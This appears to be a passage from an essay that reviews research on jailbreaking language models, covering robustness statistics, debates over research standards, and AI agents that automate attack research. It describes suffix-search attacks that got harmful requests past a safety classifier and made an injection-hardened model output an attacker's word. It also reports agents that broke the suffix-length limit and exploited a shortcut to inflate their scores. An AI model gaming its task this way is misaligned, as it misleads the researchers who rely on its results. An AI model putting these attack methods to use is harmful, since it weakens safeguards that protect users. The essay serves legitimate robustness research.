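Some of these comparisons favor the newer model by design. OpenAI built its fixed set of jailbreak prompts from attacks aimed at earlier GPT models, so those models were bound to do badly on it. To check that Astra had not just learned to recognize its training attacks, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacking program that was not used in training. Astra also did better than earlier models against new attackers that could adjust their strategy over several messages. This is good evidence that the training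 generalizes, though OpenAI both chose the attackers and trained the defense.

The injection figures also illustrate the difference between typical attacks and the worst case. The failure rate fell 18-fold, from 3.77 to 0.21 percent. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the probability that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds would fall from 98 to 19 percent. With 1,000 attempts against the newer model, it would rise to 88 percent. Real attempts vary in difficulty, so these probabilities are illustrations, not forecasts. But a low average failure rate gives limited protection from an attacker who can keep trying.

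Rando and colleagues are therefore right that the worst case remains unsolved, if solving it means that no jailbreak exists. But a safeguard that makes a jailbreak take a day instead of ten minutes will still stop some attackers and give a company time to notice others. It helps less when people share what they find, because only the first person to discover a universal jailbreak has to do the hard work. Discovery may also become easier, because in February 2026 the AI Security Institute introduced an automated method for producing universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

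Much of this progress is hard for other researchers to use because the institute and the developers publish outcomes but withhold many details, for good reasons. FAR.AI is more optimistic. It traced every weakness it found to a known class of attack that some developer already defends against. If that is right, the weaker companies could catch up by using existing knowledge, and the gap between $58 and $14,000 exists largely because some companies have applied that knowledge and others haven't.

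### Which papers are worth writing

In an essay for ICLR Blogposts, Rando also advises individual researchers to ask, before starting a project, whether it will uncover a new vulnerability or only exploit an old one better. He compares jailbreak research to the ImageNet competition, in which teams tried to classify photographs more accurately, and thinks too many papers report a slightly higher success rate on models that everyone knows are vulnerable. He would welcome a systematic break of a defense that people believe in, or an attack on a new kind of system, but not another jailbreak that relies on a fictional scenario or an encoding. As evidence that small improvements matter little, he notes that researchers still test models with the original GCG attack rather than its slightly better successors.

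Rando's example of a healthier field is research on buffer overflows. In this kind of attack, a program receives more data than it has room for, and the excess overwrites neighboring memory, which can give the attacker control. *Smashing the Stack for Fun and Profit* explained the technique in 1996. Finding the same flaw in one more program helped that program's users but taught researchers little. They learned more when attackers got around a new protection that stopped computers from running injected code. The attackers reused code already in memory, which showed that the protection had blocked one way of exploiting the flaw without fixing it.

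One weakness of the comparison is that jailbreak researchers often can't tell a new class of attack from a new example of an old one, whereas programmers can because they know exactly why a buffer overflows. Surveys have put PAIR, ArtPrompt and CodeAttack into one class or three without an agreed explanation of why the attacks work. Rando's rule is easy to apply to an obvious variant, but in harder cases researchers need that missing explanation.

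Rando also records objections from colleagues. One is that researchers are poor judges of their own work, so reviewers need to help enforce the rule. Another is that incremental papers bring people into the field and build shared knowledge that may later lead to a breakthrough. Rando largely agrees with this second point, but thinks the same people would achieve more on less crowded problems. A third objection is that systems are becoming more robust. He replies that most of the gain comes from complex closed systems, which are also harder to study.

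Small variations have also been useful as a collection, which supports his colleagues' side. Kirch and colleagues needed 35 attack methods to test whether jailbreaks share a mechanism, and Angell and colleagues needed 33 strategies to study transfer. Many of those attacks would probably have failed Rando's test as separate papers, yet collecting them made better research possible. Success rates are a bad guide to which attacks to collect. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, role-play never worked on the model but provided some of the most useful examples for defending it. This is a reason to archive variants in a common format, though not to write a paper about each one.

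Schwinn and colleagues advise researchers on how to design experiments. They think current tests confuse whether a model has the right aims with whether it keeps to them under attack. Some tests, for instance, count it as a security failure when a model reproduces copyrighted text, but some models do this without any attack because nobody trained them not to. A low score on such a test may reflect the developer's policy rather than the model's robustness.

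Schwinn and colleagues recommend testing one kind of harm at a time and working on smaller problems with clear measures of success. They also want academics to use open models that others can run, even if breaking a famous commercial product attracts more attention. Shared leaderboards would then make the results comparable. The researchers committed to reviewing their own arguments after a year or more, which few position papers do.

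A leaderboard can produce lasting results if every score on it is provisional. RobustBench gave researchers a comparable record over several years, and a model's score could drop when a better attack appeared. This only partly answers the objections to leaderboards. Rando's complaint about competitions seems to apply to them too, Schwinn and colleagues themselves blame earlier failures on a narrow focus on benchmark numbers, and some defenders took a good RobustBench score as proof of security.

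The more basic disagreement is over how narrow a problem should be. Rando and colleagues see two good reasons to study attacks: to expose dangers in real systems and to understand the failures scientifically. They want each paper to state which it is pursuing. Amazon's jailbreak serves the first purpose well. It led to a change in a deployed product, even though it came with no precise definition of harm and no explanation of the failure. For scientific work, Rando and colleagues want formal problems like the perturbation budget, even if real attackers would ignore the limits.

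Researchers risk solving a formal problem that doesn't matter. The evidence from images is still encouraging. Adversarial training and certification both grew out of an artificial limit on how much an attacker could change an image, and researchers later used adversarially trained networks to test explanations of why classifiers fail. A narrow problem is safest to work on when solving it is necessary for solving the real one, because failure on the narrow problem then shows that the real one is also unsolved, whatever attackers do in practice.

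### Proof, observation and refutation

Researchers in the wider field of computer security were arguing about how scientific their work was before language models became a target. In 2017, Herley and van Oorschot observed in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit* that security researchers made little use of ideas that most other sciences agree on.

One of these ideas is the difference between proof and observation. A proof is certain, but only for things that satisfy its assumptions, and no proof can guarantee that the real world satisfies them. For example, the law of falling bodies assumes a vacuum. It works for a brick but not for a feather, and people know this from dropping things, not from the mathematics. Herley and van Oorschot conclude that a mathematical model should be judged by its predictions, however reasonable its assumptions look.

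Certified defenses fit this description. No change within the certified radius can alter the smoothed classifier's answer, but only observation can show whether attackers keep their changes that small. Similarly, the theorems in Chen and colleagues' theory of refusal-escape directions may be correct and still fail to describe attacks like PAIR, which seemed to change the model's assessment of the harm itself.

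Observation has the opposite limitation. It can't prove that all swans are white, however many white swans we see, though a single black swan would refute the claim. Herley and van Oorschot follow the philosopher Karl Popper in asking that scientific claims be falsifiable. "This defense stops every attack within the budget" meets that standard, and attackers have refuted many such claims. Even a long run of failed attacks would not prove one.

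One successful attack confirms the pessimist's claim that every model can be jailbroken for a given model, but no number of failures can refute it, because a better attacker might always come along. The AI Security Institute's unbroken record of successful attacks is strong evidence for the claim about the models it tested. To say something testable about future models, a researcher has to add a limit on effort, such as a number of tries, hours or dollars. Hughes and colleagues did this, as did Biroli, by predicting the results of 10,000 random alterations from much smaller samples, and either forecast could have turned out wrong.

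Vague terms can also protect a claim from refutation. Herley and van Oorschot give the example of the claim that no true Scotsman puts sugar in his porridge, which nobody can disprove while "true" is undefined. "Jailbreak" can be vague in the same way. SecurityWeek reported that, soon after Claude Fable 5 came out, Anthropic disputed an allegation that someone had jailbroken it. Without an agreed definition, outsiders could hardly tell who was right. Anthropic later published a list of the cyber harms that its classifiers are and are not meant to block, and a draft scale for the severity of jailbreaks. A list published in advance makes it easier to show that the safeguards have failed.

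Herley and van Oorschot don't want all security research to follow strict scientific rules, because much of it is engineering. Engineers also learn from regular observation, even without a general theory. Layered safeguards are progress of this kind. Developers find out what attackers do and make it harder, which protects people now but may not help anyone predict how the next system will fail.

### Attack research without researchers

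Much of the work in an attack paper is getting a defense to run, trying known methods and adjusting them, and AI agents can now do part of this. In the first version of *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini and colleagues had agents try to break image defenses in four stages. Of 51 implementations of published defenses, the agent with the best result got 31 to run, computed gradients through 22, and produced a working one-step attack on 13 and a working many-step attack on 11.

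Of the 40 failures, 29 came before the agent had a gradient to follow, so software caused more trouble than the attack itself. The agents broke none of the 16 defenses written for an outdated version of a programming library. They did no better when they could read the paper describing the defense, and an earlier attack paper on the same defense made no significant difference. Attempts cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defense, depending on the model.

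The newest published scores are higher. Carlini and colleagues report that a single agent using Claude Opus 4 broke 30 percent of the published defenses and 79 percent of the simplified exercises, somewhat less than several agents achieved together. The older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75 percent of the exercises but only 13 percent of the published defenses, so results on the exercises overstate what an agent can do with real research code. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and coding agents have improved a great deal since, so current ones would probably do better.

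In *Claudini* (2026), first released in March, Panfilov, Romov and colleagues asked agents to invent a method that works on many defenses, rather than break one defense at a time. An agent received a library of more than 30 published attacks that optimize suffixes, along with their results. It then repeatedly proposed a new search method, programmed it, tested it with a fixed amount of computing and studied the outcome.

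In one experiment, the agent attacked GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open OpenAI model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. The agent developed its methods on a single harmful request, and the researchers tested them on 40 others. The best published method got 47.5 percent of these past the filter, while the methods from two independent runs of the agent got 75 and 80 percent past it. An earlier version of the paper's abstract gives 40 percent for the agent and at most 10 percent for existing methods. The agent's advantage was large in both versions, but the absolute success rates evidently depend on the details of the test.

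In a second experiment, the researchers tested whether the methods worked on more than one target. The agents developed their methods on three small models, searching for text that would make a model output a random sequence of tokens. The researchers then used these methods against MetaSecAlign, a larger model trained to ignore injected instructions. The best ones made it output an attacker's chosen word in all 50 test cases. The strongest published method succeeded in 82 percent, even after a conventional program had tuned its settings. The agents had found better ways to search that also worked on a model and a task they had never seen.

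Yet Panfilov and colleagues saw no fundamentally new algorithm. The agents mostly merged published methods and adjusted their settings, and one successful combination went through 46 such adjustments. The few new ideas were ways to get a stalled search moving again. The researchers suspect that their setup held the agents back by making them run a complete attack every time, whereas a person would check partial results along the way. Two agents built on different models arrived at the same basic idea, perhaps because it was the easiest improvement to find from that starting point.

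The agents did much worse without the library. When Claude Opus 4.6 started with only the original GCG attack and internet access, its lowest loss was 2.12, compared with 0.12 when it had all the earlier methods and their results. GPT-5.5's lowest loss was 6.03 without the library and 1.06 with it. This complicates the case against incremental papers. Each small improvement may have looked unimportant, but together they gave the agents material they could not easily replace. The library meets the definition of cumulative knowledge, at least as knowledge of how to search, but it does not explain why the models fail.

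Agents also repeat some of the field's bad habits. After one agent ran out of real improvements, it exceeded the permitted suffix length and tried many random starting points until the score looked better. The gains disappeared on new requests. Another agent found a shortcut that met the practice task's target without improving the search. Panfilov and colleagues caught these cases because they kept separate test data and read what the agents did. Anyone who automates attack research will need to do the same.

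They propose that every new defense should have to survive attacks by such agents before anyone believes the claims made for it. That would be a large improvement on fixed sets of old attacks, but surviving a weak automated attacker is weak evidence of robustness. *APEX* (2026), which presents a defense for AI agents, tried the automated attacks from *AutoDojo* on a setup using DeepSeek-V4-Flash. These attacks barely improved on the original ones, so the study left them out of its adaptive tests. A less careful team could have reported the same result as proof of robustness.

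The standard for attack papers has risen. Panfilov and colleagues ask researchers to compare new methods with agent-tuned versions of old ones, since an apparent advance may disappear when the older method is tuned as carefully. If an agent can find the next combination in about a hundred experiments, a higher success rate is no longer much of a contribution by itself. A new attack is worth more if its result contradicts what an explanation predicted. Agents could help test an explanation by producing many attacks that weren't used to build it, but someone still has to propose an explanation that the attacks could contradict.
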